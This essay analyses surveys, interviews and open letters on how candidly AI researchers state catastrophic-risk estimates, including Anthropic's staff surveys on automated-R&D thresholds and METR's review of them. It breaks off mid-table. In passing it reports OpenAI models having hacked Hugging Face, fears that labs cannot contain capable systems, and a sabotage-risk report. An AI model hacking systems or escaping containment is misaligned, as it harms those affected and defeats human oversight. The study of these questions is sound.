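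Bensinger published the questions about a week before the answers, and three readers guessed that the average on the first question would be 14%, 18% and about 20%. The actual average was 30%. The reader who guessed 18% put his own estimate at 20% but expected the median respondent to say 10%. The actual median was 20%. Pluralistic ignorance would produce this pattern, but these were only three volunteers. The reader who guessed 14% underestimated both MIRI staff and people elsewhere. He expected them to average 40% and 7%, while respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 70% and those who named another employer averaged about 19%.

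### The respondents who left their employer blank

The optional employer field gives the best clue about candor. Of the 44 respondents, the 17 who left it blank averaged 45% on the second question, with a median of 35%. The 22 who named an employer other than MIRI averaged 28%, with a median of 26%, and the five who named MIRI averaged 80%.

This is roughly what one would expect if researchers dislike having their names or employers attached to high estimates. Someone who believes 60% but works at a company that would prefer a lower figure can answer honestly and leave the employer field blank. She would probably also avoid stating the number at a conference. If many researchers did the same, the estimates they publish under their own names would be too low, even if no one had lied.

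However, some of the 17 people in the blank group may work at MIRI. Each MIRI respondent who answered 80% would raise the group's average by about 3 points, so five or six of them would explain the whole 17-point gap. That would require replies from 10 or 11 of the 17 MIRI staff whom Bensinger invited, or about 60%, compared with about a third of everyone else. This is possible, since the survey came from a colleague. If MIRI staff replied at the average rate, only one or two of them would be in the blank group, and they would account for 3 to 6 points of the gap.

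Excluding MIRI staff from only one group also exaggerates the gap. If MIRI staff were as likely as anyone else to leave the employer field blank, the fair comparison is between all 27 people who named an employer, who averaged 37.5%, and the 17 who didn't, who averaged 44.6%. The difference is then about 7 points. If answers varied as much as they did in a similar 2026 survey, the margin of error for groups this small is about 15 points either way.

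Some respondents may also have left the field blank because they had no employer to name, since Bensinger invited people who had recently left OpenAI. People who had just left could well be more worried than those who stayed, regardless of what they felt able to say. No respondent listed DeepMind, although Bensinger had sent the survey there, so either its researchers didn't reply or some of them are among the 17.

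Differences in how people read the question may matter more than any of this. One respondent answered 56% to the second question but said he would answer 38% if he took the wording literally. Another answered 50% but thought 15% fitted the most plausible narrow reading. His two numbers differ by 35 points, twice the gap between the blank group and the others, and he disclosed both.

### The 2020 survey

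Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed a similar population in August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They invited 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at organizations including MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 (56%) replied. Clarke et al. mostly wanted to know which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers found most likely, so they asked respondents to assume that one had happened and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all. The median respondent rated their confidence in these answers at 2 on a scale from 0 (random selection) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

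They also asked how likely an AI catastrophe was overall. One of the three later reported in the online discussion of Bensinger's survey that the average estimate was 23% and the median 10%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the average was 12% and the median 5%.

These numbers are well below Bensinger's, even though the 2020 question should have produced higher answers because it covered more ways for things to go wrong, including deliberate misuse of AI. Part of the explanation is that only one of the 43 respondents who gave an affiliation in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Without those five, his average on the second question falls from 40% to 35%, which closes less than a third of the gap.

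### Public estimates and unsigned ones

When Bensinger published his results, a reader who kept a database of published risk estimates compared them with it. Bensinger's averages were about the fourth highest of some fifteen entries. Twelve of those entries were estimates that individuals had given under their own names. Of these, nine were lower than Bensinger's results, one was about the same or a little higher, and two were clearly higher.

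This fits the suspicion that people say less in public, but the comparison is very rough. Some of the public estimates covered only the next hundred years or only the time before 2070, and one covered a single kind of AI failure. The reader who made the comparison warned others to be very cautious about the result.

Another researcher, who had answered the 2020 survey, said he had felt uneasy about giving his real probabilities even though he thought the surveyors had anonymized the answers. He was about to put 65% on things he expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, and he worried that this would make him or his community look weird. He gave his true numbers anyway. But after two conversations with people he thought high numbers would put off, he noticed that he had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low chances of transformative AI within ten years.

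His account is one person's memory, but he disliked the effect he reports in himself, and someone who wanted to make the field look good would have little reason to invent it. It is also a case of social desirability bias that the speaker noticed only afterward, and such a person could truthfully say that he had never hidden his views.

The reader with the database objected that if anonymity frees people to give higher numbers, anonymous surveys should generally produce higher numbers than public statements do, and they had not. Three earlier anonymized surveys (a 2008 conference poll, a survey of machine learning researchers, and the August 2020 survey) had all produced lower averages or medians than Bensinger's on roughly similar questions. He said one could attribute the difference to chance and still blame publicity for the rest, but that this looked like adjusting the theory after the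 fact. He thought it more likely that something about Bensinger's survey had attracted pessimists or encouraged high answers.

The researcher replied that only the 2020 survey was a relevant counterexample, because the 2008 poll was too old and machine learning researchers reason differently about the subject. That seems right, and it leaves two surveys that disagree. Still, anonymous surveys of overlapping populations can differ by 17 points on average, as large as the effect that the candor theory would have to explain.

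His own unease also makes the theory harder to test. If people hold back even when they think a survey is anonymous, then both low and high numbers in an anonymous survey are compatible with widespread concealment. Someone who believes the theory should say in advance what result would count against it. The obvious one would be no difference between the same people's public and private numbers.

### The surveyor's reputation and the answer scale

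Bensinger suggested that his reputation might have raised the answers. Some respondents had followed the online argument that led to the survey, which could have given them a number to start from, and many knew that he thought the risk was high. He checked whether his colleagues had replied in unusual numbers and found that MIRI staff made up 15% of the people he invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. This is mild reassurance about who answered, but it doesn't show whether acquaintances at other organizations gave him higher estimates than they would have given a stranger.

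The design of the 2020 survey probably pushed answers down. Respondents chose from a list of 33 probabilities, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger pointed out that such a list makes low answers look more normal. The list started at 0.0001%, and on his screen figures as high as 65% appeared only after scrolling down three pages. A respondent with no firm view who picked the middle of the list would choose 20%, compared with 50% on an evenly spaced scale.

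The surveyors had a sensible reason for giving respondents a list of probabilities to choose from. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (Clarke, 2021) reports a survey specialist's advice that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves, and that sliding scales take about twice as long and create odd clusters of answers. A commenter with survey experience disagreed with the advice against sliders. The list was meant to help people who think the risk is tiny, but it may also have suggested to everyone else that small numbers were expected.

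The format of a question can greatly change the answers. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, mentions an experiment in its account of its methods in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after they had seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, notes that researchers have observed this effect only once, as far as she knows, and doubts that anyone who means 0.0001% would write 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of respondents who hadn't, which also counts against the idea that the larger figures come from carelessness.

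Bensinger's average is probably too high and the 2020 survey's too low, so part of the gap between them probably comes from these biases. The pages of comments that respondents wrote for Bensinger suggest that another part comes from the wording of the questions. Clarke makes a similar complaint about the 2020 survey. He says that when concepts are vague, respondents may answer different questions without the surveyors noticing, and the surveyors then average the answers as if they were comparable. He would now use more open questions and seriously consider interviews.

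### Does the funder shape the questions?

The argument about sponsors has centered on AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers in general. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one.

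AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which also fund work on catastrophic AI risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers argue that this background influenced AI Impacts' survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He said that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered and regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

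In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers the charge about money. She writes that such surveys have been easy to fund, so there is little reason to go out of the way to please a funder. She adds that AI Impacts spends about $100,000 on paying respondents $50 each, so that the sample doesn't consist mainly of people who care about the topic. It would be odd to spend that much on a representative sample and then spoil it to please funders.

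That is a fair defense against the charge of deliberate distortion, but it doesn't address a subtler effect. A funder could give money to people who already find extinction the most interesting question, and they could then ask about it in good faith, without changing a question or an answer to please anyone. One would expect funding to come easily if the funder liked the questions.

Grace has better evidence on whether the survey attracted worried people. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Among respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought, the median estimate was still 5%. In 2024 she let people who declined say why, and two of the twelve who gave reasons objected to the consequences of this kind of research. If one non-respondent in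 ten had such motives and put the risk near zero, while the rest resembled the respondents, the true median would lie near the 45th percentile of the answers she received. By her account, that was still 5% on at least one of the two sets of extinction questions.

Her test of sponsorship was much weaker. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none, and people replied at similar rates, about 8% or 9% before reminders. She says it wasn't a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. It also measured only how many people replied, not whether their answers differed depending on the logo they saw.

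The wording of a survey question seems to matter more than who sponsors the survey. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the British responsible AI research program RAI UK, describes a survey in which AI researchers wrote down, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, which didn't make the top ten. RAI UK presents this as a correction to media hype. But a researcher could candidly write "misinformation" on that form and put a 5% chance on extinction in the AI Impacts survey, and each sponsor would have a headline that suited its interests.

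Few of these respondents were safety researchers. About 10% of the 2023 sample said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and Grace treats that as a rough upper limit on the share who belonged to the AI safety community. A sponsor's name is likely to affect safety researchers more, because they know who the sponsors are and what those sponsors believe. Bensinger invited Open Philanthropy staff, among others, to take part in his survey, and so did Clarke and colleagues in theirs.

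### Newer surveys

The numbers from 2020 and 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. They predate ChatGPT, and all the forecasts were about systems far more capable than any that existed then.

Severin Field conducted a later survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than give a probability of catastrophe. On the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

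Field counts only ten people in the safety group in one chart, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship program he was affiliated with. Fellows answering a survey by someone from their own program know roughly what he thinks, and they may expect to meet him again. The 1.7-point gap between the safety group and the academics is too large for politeness alone to explain, but the survey can't show how much of their certainty the safety group would express to a stranger.

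In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in work on catastrophic risk, surveyed its attendees and published results from the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the average was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

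A reader of the results objected that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for sharing their views and had pointed them to memos by prominent members of the same circle before polling them. One of the organizers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading any, but he accepted that the group was selected. Another reader put little credence in anonymous "experts". Anonymity prevents readers from checking whether respondents are experts, a drawback that surveyors seldom discuss.

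Under the consent rule, the published figures omit everyone who refused. If ten people averaging 60% had refused, including them would have raised the overall average from 34% to 38%. But optimists who felt out of place at such a meeting might also have refused, which would make the published figure too high.

One result is weak evidence against strategic exaggeration. Only 15% of respondents put technical AI safety research among their three choices for the kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, which ranked it tenth of 14 options. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. People who exaggerate a danger to attract money to their field would usually also say that the field needs more money. The result is weaker evidence about the attendees who work in advocacy and policy, because their own fields ranked highly.

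The medians of 10% in 2020, 30% in 2021 and 25% in 2026 are not comparable enough to show a trend in either belief or candor. The 2026 question named disempowerment and had a deadline, the 2021 question had no deadline and a vaguer outcome, and the respondents came from different lists. The surveys show only that researchers who were promised some privacy have repeatedly given two-digit medians.

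### What the surveyors promised

| Survey | Could answers be traced? | Who saw the raw answers | Employer | What readers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Confidential, under a promise to participants | The three surveyors only | 43 of 75 gave an affiliation | Summary figures, with a fuller version available on request |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Confidential where people gave a name, which he removed before publication | Bensinger | Optional, and 27 of 44 answered | A spreadsheet of individual answers with employers, where given, and comments |
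| AI Impacts, 2023 | Confidential in practice, since Grace could see names | The survey team | Industry and academia compared | Results for the sample and for large groups |
| Field, 2025 | Sent to people whom Field had identified | Field, the sole author | Type of work | Averages and percentages by type of work |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Published only with the respondent's consent | The organizers | No breakdown by employer | Summary figures, charts and unsigned comments |

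At least three of these surveys were confidential rather than anonymous. Paying respondents makes strict anonymity difficult, because the surveyor has to know where to send the money. Surveyors can keep the payment list separate from the answers, but respondents have to trust that they do.

The 2020 survey came with the clearest promise of anonymity, which made its results harder to analyze and publish. According to Clarke, the team took a while to spell out what it could publish in terms that every participant accepted. The surveyors later wanted a couple more people to help with the analysis but couldn't bring them in, because they had promised that only the three of them would see the raw data. They also published only an abbreviated version of the results, so outsiders can't check whether respondents who named no employer gave higher estimates, as they did in Bensinger's survey.

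Bensinger took the opposite approach. He removed names, standardized the employers, shuffled the rows and released nearly everything else. Anyone can use his data to test the candor theory, but the extra detail also makes it easier for colleagues to work out who said what.

### Working out who answered

Even an average can reveal individual answers when the group is small. Field reports nine averages for safety researchers to two decimal places, and all of them match a whole number divided by seven. For example, 13/7 rounds to 1.86 and 30/7 rounds to 4.29. No other group size up to ten fits. So seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, although his chart shows ten.

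On the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, the safety researchers averaged 1.29, which means that their seven answers added up to nine. The lowest possible total is seven, if everyone strongly disagrees. Only two combinations give nine:

1. Six people answered 1 and one person answered 3.
2. Five people answered 1 and two people answered 2.

Nobody in the group agreed with the statement, so anyone who knows that a particular safety researcher rated it knows that she disagreed or was neutral. If one of the seven answered 3, he can work out that the other six all answered 1. Rounding the average to one decimal place wouldn't have hidden the total, since the possible averages for seven people are about 0.14 apart and each rounds to a different figure. Rounding to the nearest half point would have left four possible totals.

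This leak is harmless, because safety researchers are expected to doubt the off switch. But if seven people on a company's safety team rated the statement "My employer takes safety seriously" and the published average was 1.29, their manager would know that no one on the team agreed.

Colleagues could identify respondents in Bensinger's spreadsheet, because each row shows one person's two numbers, and often an employer, a type of work and a comment. Five rows name MIRI. If four of those five people told each other which rows were theirs, they would know that the last row belonged to the fifth. They might not know who that was, since Bensinger had invited 17 people at MIRI, but they would if the fifth person mentioned having responded. Colleagues could also recognize a comment by its style, such as the slangy, highly distinctive one from the respondent who answered 98% and 96%.

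Leaving the employer blank protects people from this kind of guesswork. It is most useful to those whose answers differ from their colleagues', which at MIRI would mean optimists. A researcher there who put the risk at 5% would have had good reason to leave it blank, and his answer would have lowered the blank group's average. It isn't possible to tell from Bensinger's data whether anyone did this, but the possibility is another reason to doubt that 45% is what researchers in general would say when they feel unobserved.

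## Surveys and confidential interviews inside AI companies

An AI company can survey its staff about models that nobody outside the company has seen, but it also pays those staff and usually prefers some answers to others. Anthropic has published accounts of five such surveys, and after one of them it contacted every employee whose answer implied a higher risk.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

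Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs as its abilities grow. A model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold when it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic must then argue that it understands the risk of the model pursuing unintended goals and has reduced that risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic surveys some of its technical staff to help judge whether a new model has reached the threshold. The respondents aren't necessarily safety researchers, and they are asked what the model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is. But a "yes" can create extra work for Anthropic, so the surveys show how one company treats answers it might not want.

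Anthropic introduced the survey in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. A few staff each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research, took notes, and said whether it could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the same exercise with a slightly larger group. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding tool, Claude Code, the most.

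In February 2026, Anthropic changed the question and the sample for its survey on Claude Opus 4.6. It asked whether three months of work on the software around the model would probably make it a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher, and it deliberately included people who weren't heavy users. It ran a similar survey on Claude Mythos Preview in April.

| Model | Staff asked | Said the model could replace a junior researcher | Contacted again |
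|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 0 | None reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 0 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 0, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 already and 3 probably within three months; 0 in Anthropic's final count | All 5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 already, and 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | None |

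Anthropic doesn't mention anonymity in any of the five accounts. The Opus 4.6 survey was confidential at best, because Anthropic could contact its five respondents directly. In a group of four or seven people who have just spent hours testing a model, colleagues would probably know who thought what.

For the three 2025 surveys, Anthropic decided in advance to treat the model as below the threshold if fewer than half of the respondents said yes and their median estimate of the productivity boost was under threefold. Under that rule, eight of the 18 people who tested Opus 4.5 could have said yes without changing the conclusion.

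Nine of those 18 people said that Opus 4.5 at least doubled their productivity. An AI company has more reason to welcome that news than to hear that its model has crossed a safety threshold, so an employee who wanted to please the company could overstate the productivity gain and understate how close the model is to the threshold in the same survey. The simpler explanation is that they answered accurately, since a near-complete replacement with caveats isn't a complete one.

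### The second conversation about Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it based its decision primarily on the staff survey. Eleven of the 16 respondents thought replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible, and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement.

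There is a good case that this corrected real mistakes. Several of the five had given other answers that conflicted with the view that the model could take over a researcher's job. Some thought it was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, and some reported very small gains from using it. Anthropic also published the first answers alongside the final count, which it wouldn't have done if it were trying to hide them.

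The first answers would have passed the 2025 rule, since five of 16 is under half and the median productivity boost was 100%, or twofold. Anthropic had also decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, in line with what the threshold would have required, so it had less to gain from changing the answers. But "none" is much more reassuring than "five of 16", and Anthropic used "none" in its Risk Report that month.

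The follow-up could have distorted the result even if nobody pressured the respondents. Anthropic spoke only to people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes that overstated the risk but not mistakes that understated it. Suppose that 20 employees answer, five of them believe the model could replace a researcher, and one in five people on each side misreads the question. One believer ticks "no" and three nonbelievers tick "yes", so the company sees seven yes answers. It talks to those seven, three of them correct themselves, and it reports four. If it had talked to all 20, it would have reported five.

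Anthropic acknowledged this kind of bias when it investigated early users' claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that each contribution was smaller or different in kind than it had first seemed, and added that its focus on positive claims introduced some selection bias.

Disagreeing is also harder in a private exchange with the team that decides whether a model is safe to release than on a form. If each of the five were equally likely to keep or drop their first answer, all five would drop it only about one time in 32. So either nearly all of them had misread the question or the conversation led some of them to change their answers. It may simply have clarified a definition, or they may have found it awkward to tell a colleague twice that the model had reached a threshold she would rather rule out.

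METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, examined the episode in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups. One of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR considered it inaccurate to say that no participant thought the model met the threshold. By METR's count, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

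METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give low-risk answers in conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the follow-ups, but it had no reason to expect that they had put strong pressure on anyone, and it classed the matter as a minor issue.

### Problems with the questions

METR was more troubled by the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 1%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, they could all have answered candidly and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

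The wording may have influenced the answers too. Respondents could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide about "ASL-4", the next tier in its system of safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities that Anthropic didn't expect to see in the next three months. METR thought this could encourage answers that made the model look less capable. The wording could also have helped employees who wanted stricter safeguards choose the answer that would support them. The survey can't separate the two effects, and with 16 respondents, one strategic answer in either direction moves the result by about 6 percentage points.

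Based on its randomized trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, which is a separate problem from whether they answer candidly.

It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, a fuller account of how much they had used the model, and either an answer option such as "<1%" or a way to enter any percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on outside evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use.

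The reviewers themselves had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of their review, an arrangement METR wants to end. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

### After the follow-up

Anthropic did not follow up with respondents about their answers on Mythos Preview, though it suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would lower the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. Five of 18 respondents (28%) gave the model at least an even chance of becoming a replacement within three months, compared with five of 16 (31%) who thought it likely for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model, so more yes answers would be expected. Samples this small could hide a real increase. If they don't, the first answers may have been mostly noise, which supports Anthropic's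 account of them, or staff may have become more reluctant to answer yes after learning that a colleague will message them if they do.

Anthropic wrote that the Mythos Preview results were consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi objected in effect that the useful question is whether the results rule out its being one, and they don't seem to. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he reports that in a longer staff survey Anthropic published later, most respondents didn't expect Mythos Preview to become a full replacement but put it close to 50/50 on ambiguous week-long tasks. Asking about separate abilities leaves less room for misreading, and so less need for a follow-up conversation.

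For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on its own daily use of the model and on a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic repeated that conclusion for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It concedes that the basis for such a judgment is hard to explain to outsiders. Outsiders can't inspect the officer's conversations, whereas METR can at least criticize the wording and count of a flawed survey.

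### An outside survey of six companies

Staff who don't want their employer to read their answers need a survey run by someone else. In 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for legal protection of AI employees who report dangers, opened a survey to anyone working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It developed the questionnaire with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which reporting channels exist. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes about ten.

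Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI says it records no IP addresses and uses no cookies, and it urges people on a work computer or network to switch to a personal device first. A company that monitors its network could see a visit to the survey even if AIWI recorded nothing.

AIWI also promises not to compare or rank the companies, and tells respondents that slanting their answers therefore won't help or hurt their employer. This removes a reason for loyal employees to flatter their company and for angry ones to smear it. But AIWI wants to use the findings to guide its own work, and respondents know that it campaigns for better protections, so someone who shares that aim could still exaggerate how hard it is to speak up. The promise also means that readers won't learn whether the barriers are concentrated at one or two firms.

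As of June 2026, AIWI had said on its survey page that it would publish a report, but it had posted no results there. The survey is therefore an example of how outsiders might question company staff, but it isn't yet evidence of what staff think.

### Checking employment without learning names

An open survey of AI company staff attracts people who don't work there, such as activists, competitors and bored strangers. The obvious check is to ask for a work email address, which identifies the respondent to the surveyor and may show the employer that she took part. AIWI describes four checks that avoid this:

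- It recruits through "verified entry points", which presumably means sending the link through channels that mostly reach company staff.
- It monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and looks for inconsistent patterns of navigation.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone inside one of the companies should be able to answer.
- After collection, it removes responses that contradict themselves in ways that suggest bad faith.

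The second check appears to conflict with AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection" at the top of the same page. Both statements could be true if the promise covers data about the device, such as its address, and the check uses only data about the session, such as how long each question took. AIWI doesn't explain this, which may put off wary respondents. Session data can also identify people. If an employer's records show one employee opening the survey at 1:58, the employer could link that person to an answer submitted at 2:03 if the answer's timestamp leaked.

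The other checks also reveal a little about respondents. A link that AIWI gave out at one company's event would reveal a respondent's employer even if she left that question blank. So would a question about trivia that only OpenAI staff should know. Checks based on knowledge also admit former employees and anyone with a friend at the company who shares the answers.

Cryptographers have a method that would verify employment more cleanly, called a blind signature. A paper version works like this:

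1. An employee writes a long random number on a slip and seals it in an envelope lined with carbon paper.
2. A checker looks at her company badge and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip.
3. At home she opens the envelope and sends the signed number to the survey with her answers.
4. The surveyor recognizes the signature and accepts each number once.

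The checker knows who took part but never saw their numbers, so the surveyor, who sees the numbers, can't tell whose they are, even if the checker and surveyor are the same person. In software, the mathematics of the signature replaces the carbon paper. The weak point is that employees have to show somebody their badge, which a frightened person may refuse to do. The number also protects nobody if only one person from a company takes part. AIWI's four checks require less of respondents but give less certainty about who they are.

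AIWI also invites respondents to book an interview under an email alias. Some of its suggestions, such as Apple's Hide My Email, conceal the real address. Others only add "+survey" to the username and leave the rest of the address visible, so an employee whose address contains her name would reveal her identity to the interviewer.

### Confidential interviews

Interviews can reveal reasons and details that a questionnaire misses, and most of what the public has heard from inside AI companies came from confidential interviews.

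In March 2024 Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on the national security risks of advanced AI. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reports that the company spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone printed excerpts of private concerns without naming the speakers or their companies. One employee described a lax approach to safety that came from a wish not to slow down. Another feared that their lab couldn't contain a highly capable system, even though the lab thought one might arrive soon.

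The interviews predate every current model, but the reason many of these people gave for not going public is still useful. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said they expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Someone with this motive may think staying quiet in public is the best way to reduce the risk, and she isn't doing it to protect her salary. Legal protection against dismissal wouldn't change her mind, because she could keep her job and still be shut out of important meetings.

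AIWI has published a larger set of 22 accounts, chosen from more than 70 cases it reviewed. Six are from people who spoke under their own names. The other 16 became public between March 2025 and February 2026 through unnamed insiders who talked to journalists. AIWI relied on public sources and invited the named people to comment, but didn't ask the companies for their side.

Few of the named six are AI safety researchers at frontier companies. They include Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and a Tesla employee who reported safety problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, comes closest. AIWI reports that all six tried internal channels first and that each case led to some change at the company. One would expect this in a collection of famous cases, because people who speak up and achieve nothing are less likely to become known. The personal outcomes varied more.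 Three of the six founded organizations that work to hold AI companies accountable, one still works for the company he criticized, and one won two court cases but can't find a job.

The unnamed accounts mostly concern conduct, for example that OpenAI cut safety tests of its leading models from months to days. Such a claim is more useful than a p(doom) because other insiders or documents can confirm it. Six of the 16 cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. More may be going wrong at those companies, their staff may be more willing to talk, or more reporters may be calling them.

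In one of the 16 cases, insiders reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to information in leaked stories. A reporter's promise of confidentiality can't prevent this kind of re-identification, so a careful source leaves out details that could identify her, which makes her account harder to check.

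In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described hour-long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier companies, some of them friends and some strangers, about their broad views on AI. Among other things, she asked what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone told her that they had no idea, that it was a scary time, and that there wouldn't be many jobs left. She called this a "quiet consensus" that large job losses are coming within a few years.

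Sun's question about career advice for a teenager is a clever one because few people have rehearsed an answer to it. Researchers who are often asked whether AI will destroy jobs have an answer ready, probably one their employers would be comfortable with. The researchers she interviewed also held widely differing political views, which makes it less likely that they were repeating the line of one camp. Still, Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed, and some were her friends. People who agree to spend an hour discussing AI's effect on the world may also be more troubled by it than those who decline.

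In conversations outside these interviews, Sun also heard influential people say that they didn't mind or would even prefer a future in which AIs make most of society's decisions, though she doesn't think this belief is common at the companies. She also describes social pressure on researchers who worry about extinction to keep quiet, because "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley. She thinks this affects technical safety work less than other kinds of caution.

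### Why quotations give no percentages

If the interviewer is honest and checked who was speaking, a selected quotation shows that at least one person in a given position holds a view. One worried employee is enough to refute the claim that nobody inside is worried. Several quotations can also show why people keep quiet, as Gladstone's interviews did, and suggest questions for a proper survey.

Published excerpts from confidential interviews can't show how common a view is. Suppose an interviewer talks to 60 company employees and prints five alarmed remarks. If only those five employees were alarmed, the share is 8%. If 50 were alarmed and she chose the five best remarks, it is 83%. Readers would see the same five remarks in both cases. TIME doesn't report how many of the 200 experts Gladstone interviewed worked at AI companies, so readers don't know how many company employees the excerpts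 were drawn from. They also can't tell whether two excerpts describe the same company.

Interviewers usually choose remarks that suit their purpose. Gladstone was arguing for government action, AIWI wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, and journalists look for striking lines. An employee who thinks her company handles safety adequately has little reason to contact any of them, and her remarks would make dull reading.

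An interviewer could do better without naming anyone by asking every participant the same core questions, having two people independently sort all the answers into categories, and publishing the counts along with the number of people who refused to take part. She could then report, for example, that 22 of 60 employees said they had kept a safety concern to themselves, which would be a real finding about those 60.

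## Named and anonymous signatures on open letters

Organizers of open letters by AI company staff often let people sign anonymously and publish only those signers' employers. All the signers endorse the same text within a few days or weeks, but some choose to withhold their names. Differences in wording and date make most comparisons of public and private views unreliable, but they matter much less when comparing named and anonymous signers of the same letter.

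The anonymous share of a letter is the fraction of its signatures that are anonymous. It measures reluctance to be named, which isn't the same as dishonesty. A Google engineer who signs anonymously may tell her colleagues what she thinks, or she may tell them she has no opinion.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

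A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day. It has 1,134 signatures, and 267 of them (24%) are anonymous. Counting them by employer gives this:

| Employer | Signatures | Named | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
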